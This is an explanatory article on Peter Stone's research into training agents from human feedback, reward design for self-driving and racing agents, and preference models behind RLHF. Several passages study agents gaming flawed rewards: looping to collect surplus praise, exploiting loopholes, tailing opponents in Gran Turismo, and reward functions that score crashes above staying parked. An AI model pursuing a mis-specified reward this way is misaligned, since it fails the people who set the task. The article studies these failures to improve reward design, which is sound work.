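# Peter Stone on reward design, learning from human preferences and the AI100 report

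## Peter Stone and the training of agents by human feedback

Peter Stone is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works on machine learning, robotics and systems in which several agents act together. Two parts of his work bear on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The first is research, mostly with his former doctoral student W. Bradley Knox, about how a person can tell a learning agent what to do and how that communication can fail. For the second, he chaired the panel that produced the 2016 report of AI100, a Stanford-based study that commissions periodic expert assessments of AI.

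Stone received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 1998 under Manuela Veloso. He discovered robot soccer at a conference in Seattle in 1994, and it drew him to learning by trial and error, as he recalled in the Sony AI interview *Sights on AI* (2023). His curriculum vitae, the University of Texas at Austin's *Research Statement*, lists 17 world titles at RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition. At Texas he founded and directs the Learning Agents Research Group. He has also been chief scientist of Sony AI, Sony's AI research arm, since July 2024; some pages give his previous post, executive director of Sony AI America, which he held until June 2024. He received the 2024 ACM/AAAI Allen Newell Award, mainly for his work on reinforcement learning, multiagent systems, transfer learning and robotics, according to ACM (2025). His other research includes ad hoc teamwork (cooperation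 with teammates an agent has never met), imitation from observation, and road intersections where self-driving cars reserve a slot instead of waiting at a light.

### Reinforcement learning on a small grid

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, a robot might have to reach a goal cell on a grid. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are moves up, down, left and right. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A reward function defines the task by giving the agent a number for each step, in this case −1 until it reaches the goal. Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole run. If the goal is four steps away, the direct route has a return of −4, and a route with two wasted steps has a return of −6. A robot that never arrives keeps losing 1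 per step. The policy with the highest return therefore takes the shortest path, even though the reward function doesn't specify a route.

A discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. At γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), about −3.44, and wandering forever is worth −10. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Every move gives the grid robot an immediate reward of −1, so it has no basis for choosing one move over another. Researchers call a task described in this way a Markov decision process, or MDP.

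A reward like this one is easy to write down, but the robot learns slowly from it because it has to reach the goal by chance before it gets any useful feedback. In the real world, this trial and error costs money or does more serious harm.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tried to cut the number of trials by drawing on a person who can recognise good behaviour but may not know how to program. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), ignores the task's own reward. The person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key for praise and another for blame. The agent fits a model of this feedback, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much praise or blame action a would draw in state s.

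In the experiments, the model was linear, a weighted sum of features of the state and action. When the trainer presses a key, the program compares the signal with the model's prediction and shifts the weights a little to reduce the error. If the trainer presses no key, the program leaves the weights unchanged, because the person may have looked away or may be content. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Knox and Stone added no random exploration. They found that negative feedback is enough to make the agent explore, because it lowers the prediction for a bad action until another action has the highest prediction. The model does not have to match the trainer's signals exactly, so long as it ranks the actions in the same order.

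People take time to react, so a fast agent may have moved on to another action before the trainer responds. TAMER handles this delay by spreading the feedback from each key press over recent actions, in proportion to the probability that each was the target. In the faster of Knox and Stone's two tasks, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed a delay of between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value equally likely. Suppose a new action begins exactly as the trainer presses the key. The action that just ended gets no credit, because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

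The slower task was Tetris, in which an action is the placement of a whole piece. Nine people trained agents, and the results come from each person's third attempt. By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The earlier method that learned fastest in the comparison cleared about 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Over the long run, however, TAMER was far from the best. A genetic algorithm had reached 586,103 lines a game, though it took 3,000 games and showed no sign of learning in the first 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. The comparison somewhat favors TAMER because it counts only the agent's games and leaves out the trainer's two practice runs.

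Mountain Car was the faster task. A simulated car sits between two hills and must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb one of them. Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of 20 attempts each, with the first run as practice. The baselines were two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard RL algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents outperformed the first version throughout. They outperformed the second for five attempts, after which the two did about equally well. Results varied with the trainer's skill, as agents with the five best trainers outperformed both versions and those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the second. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, though four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

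### Praise, discounting and agents that circle

TAMER uses only immediate feedback, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. That setting was useless on the grid with a penalty of 1 per step, but it works with a human trainer, who praises the robot as soon as it steps towards the goal. The trainer has already considered the consequences of the step, so the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback. However, the trainer has to supervise every kind of move, and the agent learns what to do without learning the purpose of the task.

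In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found a second reason for agents to be short-sighted. They looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than blame in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more praise than blame.

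An agent that adds up such feedback over time can learn to go in circles. Suppose the grid robot can go round a loop of four cells, and its trainer praises three of the moves (+1 each) and blames the fourth (−1). The loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, so the return from circling is infinite at γ = 1 and about 50 at γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the goal earns at most 4, one unit of praise for each of the four steps, because the run then ends. A robot that maximises return will therefore circle, even though it has learned its trainer's feedback correctly. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

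They first looked for it in the Mountain Car data. They used each of the 19 trainers' feedback models as a reward function and trained an RL agent on it at a range of discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. However, the trainers had taught a short-sighted agent and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one.

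A second experiment removed that doubt. Recruits from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, each trained a robot on a 30-cell grid whose shortest route took 19 moves. Each robot used one of five discount factors (γ), from 0 to 1, during training. About 40 times per move, it swept over every cell to recalculate the best long-run policy for its current feedback model, so that any failure would come from the objective rather than from a poor attempt to maximise it. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was highly significant even with only 42 trainers. Of the 42 feedback models, 35 (83.3%) had at least one loop with net praise. At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers tried to adapt by giving more blame than praise, but this usually did not prevent failure.

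One could tell people to give only negative feedback, as the −1 per step does. This works when every way of ending the run is good. But if a pit also ends the run and is closer to the start than the goal is, an agent that receives only negative feedback does best by heading for the pit.

Removing the task's ending did work. In a further experiment, the robot returned to the start when it reached the goal, and this counted as one more step in a continuous task, so reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. With this change, performance varied little among discount factors below 1, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. This was the first successful training of a far-sighted agent from live human reward. Knox and Stone (2013) had published the result the year before in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. The far-sighted agents had also learned something about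 the goal itself. Of the 19 that learned the task at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten test cells off the usual route. When the experimenters blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another, while no agent trained with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

The success depended on the agent updating its estimates for every cell many times per move. Larger tasks have far too many states for that, and practical algorithms mostly update the states near the agent. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm of this kind, the median agent needed 250 steps to find the goal for the first time instead of 70. They again attributed this to the surplus of praise. States the agent has visited carry positive estimates and unvisited ones start at zero, so the agent stays near states it has already visited, and the trainer never can praise anything near the goal. They recommended short-sighted learning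 for applications at the time and left far-sighted learning in complex tasks as an open problem.

In the version with a pit, when reaching the goal or the pit ended the run, the algorithm that was worse at maximising the feedback did better at the task. "Failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it," they wrote. This result deserves more attention than it got. The groups were small (14 and 16 trainers), but the logic holds for any agent whose reward function is slightly wrong, because the error matters more as the agent gets better at maximising that reward.

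### Human feedback together with the task's own reward

Training an agent only on human feedback is wasteful if a correct reward function exists. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two signals as complements, because human feedback gives a lot of information at every step but contains mistakes, while the task's reward gives little information but is correct by definition. They took feedback models from two of 19 Mountain Car trainers, a middling one and the best, and tried eight ways of using them in Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the expected return after taking action a in state s.

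The most effective method left those estimates unchanged and influenced only the choice of action. The agent took the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + w·Ĥ(s, a), and the weight w shrank by 2% after each attempt, so the human influence faded and the task's reward ultimately determined the agent's behavior. The second-best method, a cruder variant, let the TAMER agent make some of the decisions outright, with a probability that also shrank over time. Over 500 attempts, only these two methods collected more reward than the best trainer's TAMER agent did by itself. Adding the predicted feedback to the reward also helped when the feedback's weight shrank over time. This is a case of reward shaping, in which the designer supplements the reward that measures outcomes with extra reward to guide the agent's actions. Giving the learner the prediction as an extra input worked worse than giving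 it no human help.

The starting values of Q made a surprisingly large difference. Sarsa(λ) on its own learned best when all estimates started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where every step gives a reward of −1. With human help, starting at 0 made learning worse. The estimate for each action fell once the agent tried it, and the human model led the agent to try the good actions first, so those soon looked worse than the untried ones. Starting at about −120, roughly the total reward of a decent policy, fixed this. All of these results come from one simple task, and the comparison used the best of several settings for each method, so they are better evidence that fading advice can work than for the exact ranking of the methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) then took up the case in which the person gives feedback while the agent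 is learning from the task's reward.

### Deep networks, shifting standards and the road to RLHF

The linear model confined TAMER to tasks for which someone could design good features by hand. In 2018 Stone and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published Deep TAMER, which replaces the linear model with a deep neural network and learns from images of the screen. It compresses the images with a pretrained network and learns repeatedly from stored feedback. With 15 minutes of human feedback, an agent learned to play the Atari game Bowling, which was difficult for RL algorithms of the time, better than humans did. Although this was a single game, the result showed that the method could still learn quickly from raw images.

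A more basic objection is that TAMER treats feedback as a function of state and action, as though the same move always earned the same response. Trainers also respond to how well the agent has been doing. They may praise a clumsy step towards the goal from a beginner but criticise the same step from an agent that has done better before. COACH, a competing method from 2017, was designed around this dependence after its developers found it in experiments with human trainers. It treats feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, and uses that judgement to adjust the policy directly. As the agent improves, a good action stops being better than usual, so the method allows for praise to fade.

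Knox and Stone had partly anticipated this. They called the trainer's feedback a moving target and guessed that people raise their standards as the agent improves, so they wanted a model that could keep adjusting to new data. Such a model can handle a slow drift, but it helps less when a trainer starts giving negative feedback on adequate moves, because it may then rank them below moves that nobody has judged yet. COACH is based on a better account of how people give feedback, though TAMER still works as long as its model ranks the moves correctly.

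Pressing keys to give feedback also takes effort, while people react to what they see without being asked. In the 2020 EMPATHIC project, Knox, Stone and others trained a neural network to estimate reward from the facial reactions of people watching an agent. The network could help rank events in the task it was trained on, and they also used it to judge a robot's movements in a different task. Knox mentions this work on the Future of Life Institute's *Brad Knox* page as part of his research on alignment.

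On the same page, Knox writes that his dissertation pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach that developers later used to train large language models. In the interview with Sony AI, Stone is slightly more cautious, saying that Knox was "arguably one of the first", with a paper from 2008. Both men were involved in the work they describe, but TAMER and RLHF are clearly similar. Both use supervised learning to build a model from human judgements, and this model replaces a hand-written reward function. In RLHF, people commonly choose between two behaviours instead of pressing a key while the agent acts. The agent is then trained to maximise return under the fitted reward function, a step that TAMER left out.

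Learning from human reward was older than either. Stone had already co-written a paper on Cobot, a software agent in the online text world LambdaMOO that used people's praise and blame as the reward for an ordinary RL algorithm. TAMER added an explicit model of the trainer, which the agent could keep using after the trainer had left.

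## Flawed reward functions in self-driving research and elsewhere

TAMER spares the trainer from writing a reward function. Developers of RL agents more often write one by hand, and the agent then maximises it even if it contains mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers had done this for self-driving cars. Stone was one of the five authors, who worked at the University of Texas, Bosch and Sony AI. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, in most cases with help from the people who had written them.

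Knox and colleagues started from the rule, found in two standard textbooks, that a reward function should measure outcomes and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them. A reward function for driving might count arrivals, collisions, travel time and fuel. It should not reward the car for keeping to the middle of its lane, which is only a means to good driving and a bad one when a cyclist is riding along the edge. They then wrote eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward function. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

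1. Unsafe reward shaping: the function pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged.
2. Mismatched preferences: people agree that one drive is better than another, but it has the lower return.
3. Undesired risk tolerance: driving has a higher expected return than staying parked, even at a crash rate that people would not accept.
4. Learnable loopholes: the agent keeps doing something undesirable because it raises the return.
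5. Missing attributes: the function leaves out an outcome that matters, such as the comfort of passengers.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms count the same outcome.
7. Trial-and-error reward design: the designers adjusted the function after watching agents trained on it.
8. Incomplete specification: the paper omits the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run.

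Only one of the ten papers gave all the details in the last item.

### Hints that change the task

Designers of driving agents are tempted to use reward shaping, which adds hints to the reward function, because much of the value of a trip comes at the end, and an agent that has just started learning seldom gets that far. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping and another two arguably did. Their functions rewarded cars for steering straight, overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes. Such hints can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

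Real outcomes can also conflict with each other. For example, a car that saves fuel may be slower to accelerate out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that if the outcomes are weighted correctly, such a trade improves the drive as a whole, whereas an agent can collect more of a reward meant only as a hint while driving worse overall. Their answer depends on having the right weights, which are hard to find.

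Some shaping is safe. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are best, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In the grid task, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, with γ = 1. Each step towards the goal then earns an extra 1 and each step away loses 1, so the robot gains nothing extra by going in circles, as robots trained on surplus praise did. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none discussed a guarantee of this kind or separated the shaping rewards from the true reward. Only one discussed the harm shaping can do, reporting that its racing car stuck to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line.

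### A crashed car and a parked car

To check whether reward functions matched human preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of the nine the reward function gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

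The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, can score a crash far above staying parked. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 2 points for swerving fully into the other lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, a crash halfway at 60 km/h returns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car gets 0, so an agent that can't drive safely has no reason to stay parked. Finishing the route returns 1,003, so an agent still has a reason to avoid crashing, but almost entirely because a crash forfeits the points for the second half of the trip.

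The two functions that ranked the parked car higher could still penalize crashes too lightly. The next check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Suppose that on a 10 km route a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −10. If the car succeeds with probability p, driving has an expected return of 10p − 10(1 − p), which equals the parked car's 0 at p = 0.5. The car then completes one trip for every crash and drives half a route on the trip that crashes, so the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 10 = 15 km. A car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving than by staying parked. To raise this threshold to 500,000 km, the designer would have to score a crash at about −500,000.

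For the two remaining papers, the thresholds were 1.02 km and 0.11 km per crash. Knox and colleagues compared the thresholds with a rough estimate of about 2,000 km per crash for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 to 17. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. The calculations rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. Even so, the strictest function falls short of the estimate by a factor of about 2,000, far too much for different route lengths to explain. These thresholds describe reward functions in research papers, not crash rates of cars on the road.

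One objection is that a very large crash penalty would teach the car not to move. A beginner crashes often, so it would correctly learn that staying parked is best and would never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that the reward defines the task and should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. A penalty mild enough to keep a beginner driving is also too mild for a better driver. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. They left testing these ideas on driving to future work.

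Someone still has to decide what each outcome is truly worth. Knox and colleagues propose pricing every outcome in money, so that a designer can add up fuel, delays and injuries without inventing weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, the figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 to everyone involved and the only risk is a crash that kills one person, driving breaks even at about one death per 580,000 trips. Other outcomes are harder to price, such as time in jail for breaking the law or a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. Progress is hard to price too. If the reward is the share of the route covered, a service that always drops people off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers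 would prefer the second. Prices based on what people are willing to pay also give more weight to those with more money.

### Trial and error

Eight author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it, changed the terms or weights, and repeated this until they were satisfied. A reward function tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time they used, and it gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in later comparisons. Knox and colleagues consider the practice legitimate either when a designer is tuning hints that are kept separate from the true reward, or when watching the agent has changed the designer's idea of a good outcome and the true reward is revised to match.

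Booth, Knox and colleagues, again including Stone, studied the consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In their survey of 24 RL practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Their experiments used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number could take nine values, and Booth and colleagues had 5,196 candidates after discarding functions that were obviously wrong.

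They trained ten agents on each candidate with Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, and ranked the candidates by how much time the agents spent without hunger during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the candidates again. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor. It was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate, which sets how strongly each experience shifts the agent's estimates. Rankings of 107 functions across four algorithms were also mostly unrelated, with the highest tau at 0.25.

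Some of this is expected, because a new discount factor can change which policy is best, and noise from only ten runs per function also lowers the correlation. But the learning rate doesn't change the task, and the largest differences persisted in 1,000 further runs. Agents trained with one function averaged roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99.

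Next, 30 people with RL experience, 17 of them PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a function that failed to encode the task, meaning even a perfect agent would do the wrong thing in some layouts. Most of these functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

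Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had dropped a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly loose test, since participants tried about four functions each and a dropped function had to do better with only one algorithm to count. But some gaps were very large. One participant dropped a function that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031.

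The participants explained their thinking aloud, and 83% scored each state by how good it seemed in itself, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The agent maximises the sum of these rewards, so its best policy is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking sounds sensible. By staying at the water and drinking, it collects 0.3 at almost every step, or about 60 over the run, whereas walking to the food risks thirst and a string of −1s. These participants had RL training, but they judged single steps in much the same way as ordinary people who had trained agents with praise.

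Nearly all of them (97%) also used shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger. The study used one toy task with a known measure of success, and most participants were students. The percentages may therefore not carry over to professional teams, although real tasks are harder to specify.

### GT Sophy

Stone has also worked on GT Sophy, a system whose designers had to write a difficult reward function themselves. It is Sony AI's driver for the Gran Turismo racing games, and it beat some of the world's best players in 2021. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) described it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, with Stone among the 27 authors. The agent earned reward for progress around the track and lost it for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing traction. With only these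 terms, it could learn to sit behind a fast opponent, where it made good progress without risking a collision. The team therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them.

Racing etiquette was harder to encode. Human stewards judge collisions in context, but the game registers only that two cars have touched. When the team tried basing the penalty on blame, the stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalised every collision regardless of fault and added penalties for those that were probably unacceptable. The stewards and test drivers again found agents trained without parts of this penalty too unsportsmanlike.

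Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Digital Trends that the team had found its agent too aggressive two weeks before an event. Sony AI says that in a single week the team changed the reward parameters, trained new agents and tested them. On the Gran Turismo website, Wurman said they had all underestimated how hard it would be to get sportsmanship right.

This is trial-and-error reward design, and several of the other checks reveal problems too. Wurman and colleagues call the track terms shaping rewards and mix them with outcome terms. The collision terms are redundant, since one bump can trigger two penalties. They also create a mismatch with human preferences, because they penalize a car that another driver hits from behind, even though it isn't at fault. The function does better on loopholes. The passing reward closed the loophole about following, and because its gains and losses cancel,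 an agent can't earn extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car. The team also relied on stewards and test drivers to decide how much contact was too much, which comes close to the human standard that the risk-tolerance check calls for.

Part of the tuning fits the exception for designers who learn what they want by watching. Sony AI's Alisa Devlic says the team had neither precise rules of etiquette nor a dataset to learn from. The penalty for every collision is harder to excuse, because the stewards' standard had not changed. The team chose a cruder measure of that standard because the agents then behaved better. That was a reasonable way to win a race fairly, but the same function might not work with another algorithm or in another setting.

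### Scoring and automating reward design

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), including Knox and Booth but not Stone, turned the check for mismatched preferences into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of behaviours, and the designer calculates which behaviour in each pair has the higher return under the reward function. If the person's ranking matches the returns on P pairs and conflicts with them on Q, and there are no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q). It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The safe shaping described above leaves it unchanged if both behaviours in each pair start from the same conditions.

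In their example, a safe drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above the parked car. A person would reverse those two and agree on the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. One weakness of the coefficient is that it counts every pair equally, so it can be fairly high even when the reward function gets the most important pair wrong.

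Eleven RL practitioners tested the coefficient on Hungry Thirsty by choosing between ready-made reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The rankings in this test came from the task's known measure of success, which a real-world designer would not have.

Stone co-wrote the next two papers. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to do the trial and error of reward design. The user describes the goal in words, here to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A language model writes ten reward functions, five are chosen using the coefficient, and an RL algorithm trains an agent on each of the five. A model that can process video compares the agents in pairs, a person comments on the winner,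 and the language model revises the function. The process runs for four rounds.

The final agents from all ten runs stayed within GT Sophy's limits for collisions and time off the track, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a model's comments replaced the person's, only three of the ten agents stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. The coefficient probably contributed little, since it needed about 100 comparisons to predict success reliably and the runs collected only ten per round. All the tests used one car on one track, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both models are old, so current ones may well do better.

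The system still designs rewards by trial and error, only faster. Of the 200 functions that the language model wrote, 55% rewarded the car for staying near the centre line, the kind of hint that Knox and colleagues had criticised in work on self-driving cars.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient on eleven practitioners who had to set reward weights themselves. They tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, to match the preferences of one of the researchers. Agents trained on the six reward functions tuned with the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five tuned without it. Participants who used the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were very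 small. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 points, which in a group of five means that one person's function worked almost perfectly and the other four almost never did.

Participants who had the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward functions to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. On Lunar Lander, these functions led to landings on the pad 70% of the time, about as good as the functions tuned by hand with the coefficient. The game's own reward function achieved 100%. Both methods assume that the person's stated preferences are right and that people prefer whichever behaviour has the higher return.

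## Models of human preference: reward or regret

In RLHF, people usually choose between two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour. To find the reward function that best predicts these choices, a program needs a preference model, a formula that uses a reward function to calculate the probability that a person will choose one segment over another.

Nearly all RLHF research has used the same formula. It adds up the rewards within each segment, which gives the segment's partial return, and assumes that people tend to choose the segment with more:

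P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers segment σ₁ to segment σ₂, and Σr(σ) is the partial return of σ. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the difference in partial returns, x, into a probability. Equal partial returns give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%, so people sometimes choose the worse segment, but rarely when it is much worse. Training adjusts the reward function to reduce the loss, which is high when the formula gives a low probability to the choices people made.

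Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people look at more than the rewards inside a segment. Stone was one of the six authors. They proposed that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of an action is the difference between the two, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its actions:

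regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

The segments swap places in the second formula because lower regret is better. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a), is the negative of a single action's regret. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

The two models make different predictions even on the small grid where every step has a reward of −1. Take two segments of two steps each, one heading towards the goal and the other away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose between them at random. Each step away from the goal has a regret of 2, because the robot loses 1 for taking it and another 1 for undoing it. The segment heading away therefore has a regret of 4, while the one heading towards the goal has a regret of 0, and the regret model predicts a 98% chance that people will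 choose the segment heading towards the goal.

When actions have no random effects, a segment's regret equals V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)), so the model counts how promising the start and end states are as well as the partial return. Knox and colleagues give the example of a segment that shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash. This segment has a higher partial return than one in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape, though most people would prefer the scrape.

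### What choices can reveal

A preference model is identifiable if, when people follow it exactly and compare every pair of segments infinitely often, their choices are always enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable. The proof relies on regret having a minimum of zero, which a segment reaches only if every action in it is optimal. The segments that people rank highest therefore contain all the optimal actions and no others, and these actions determine the optimal policies. Any reward function that reproduces the choices must rank the same segments highest, so it has the same optimal policies.

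Partial return has no such fixed point, and Knox and colleagues found three settings in which it fails.

The first case is when people choose without any noise. Imagine a safe action with a return of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and getting a return of -10. People who always choose the higher partial return rank winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, so these rankings don't show whether to take it. Noisy choices would help, because how often people choose one outcome over another shows how large the difference is.

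The second is when runs can differ in length, as they do in any task that ends at a goal. If a designer adds 2 to every reward on the grid, each step earns +1 instead of −1. Every two-step segment gains 4, so the differences between segments and the probability of each choice stay the same. But a robot four steps from the goal, which used to get −4 by walking straight there, now gets +4 and can get more by never arriving. People's choices therefore can't be used to distinguish a reward function that favors reaching the goal from one that favors avoiding it. Under the regret model they can, because adding the constant changes which actions are optimal and therefore which segments people prefer.

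The third is when segments are one step long. Partial return is then just the immediate reward, so the choices contain no information about the discount factor, which often affects which policy is best. Language models are commonly trained on comparisons of this kind.

These are results about ideal data, and they don't show that real people choose by regret.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues studied how people actually choose by teaching Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run. It loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions gave these rewards in dollars. After playing the game, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. They dropped anyone who did badly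 on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for people's actual answers. Both models are only modestly better than guessing, though some people answered that the two segments were the same, and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on those answers. A separate test gave clearer evidence that partial return doesn't fully explain people's preferences. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more (a rank correlation of about 0.3 or higher, p < 0.0001).

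Knox and colleagues then split the preferences into equal parts, learned a reward function from each part and computed the best policy for it. With samples of about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's usually scored slightly higher. The regret model's main advantage here was that it needed less data. The researchers had also collected a second batch of preferences solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model's policies did worse than moving at random.

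The study used a single small grid and told people the reward function, so they didn't have to work out what they valued. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues made the test harder for their model by designing the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was often unclear. Even so, people judging a surgeon or a chess program may know far less. The model is also harder to use in practice because regret depends on the best policy for the reward function, and that policy changes whenever training adjusts the function. Knox and colleagues approximated it from a set of policies prepared in advance, but this may be difficult in a complex task.

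The study is also limited because no move in the game had a random outcome, so a good decision always led to a good result. Its results support the claim that people consider where a segment leads, but they don't show whether people would judge a gamble, such as buying a lottery ticket, by the decision or by the outcome.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), again with Stone, offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* for why methods built on partial return work well even if it describes people so poorly. The usual method fits a function whose sum over each segment predicts people's choices. If people choose by regret, that function is the optimal advantage. Developers then call it a reward function and train an agent to maximise its sum.

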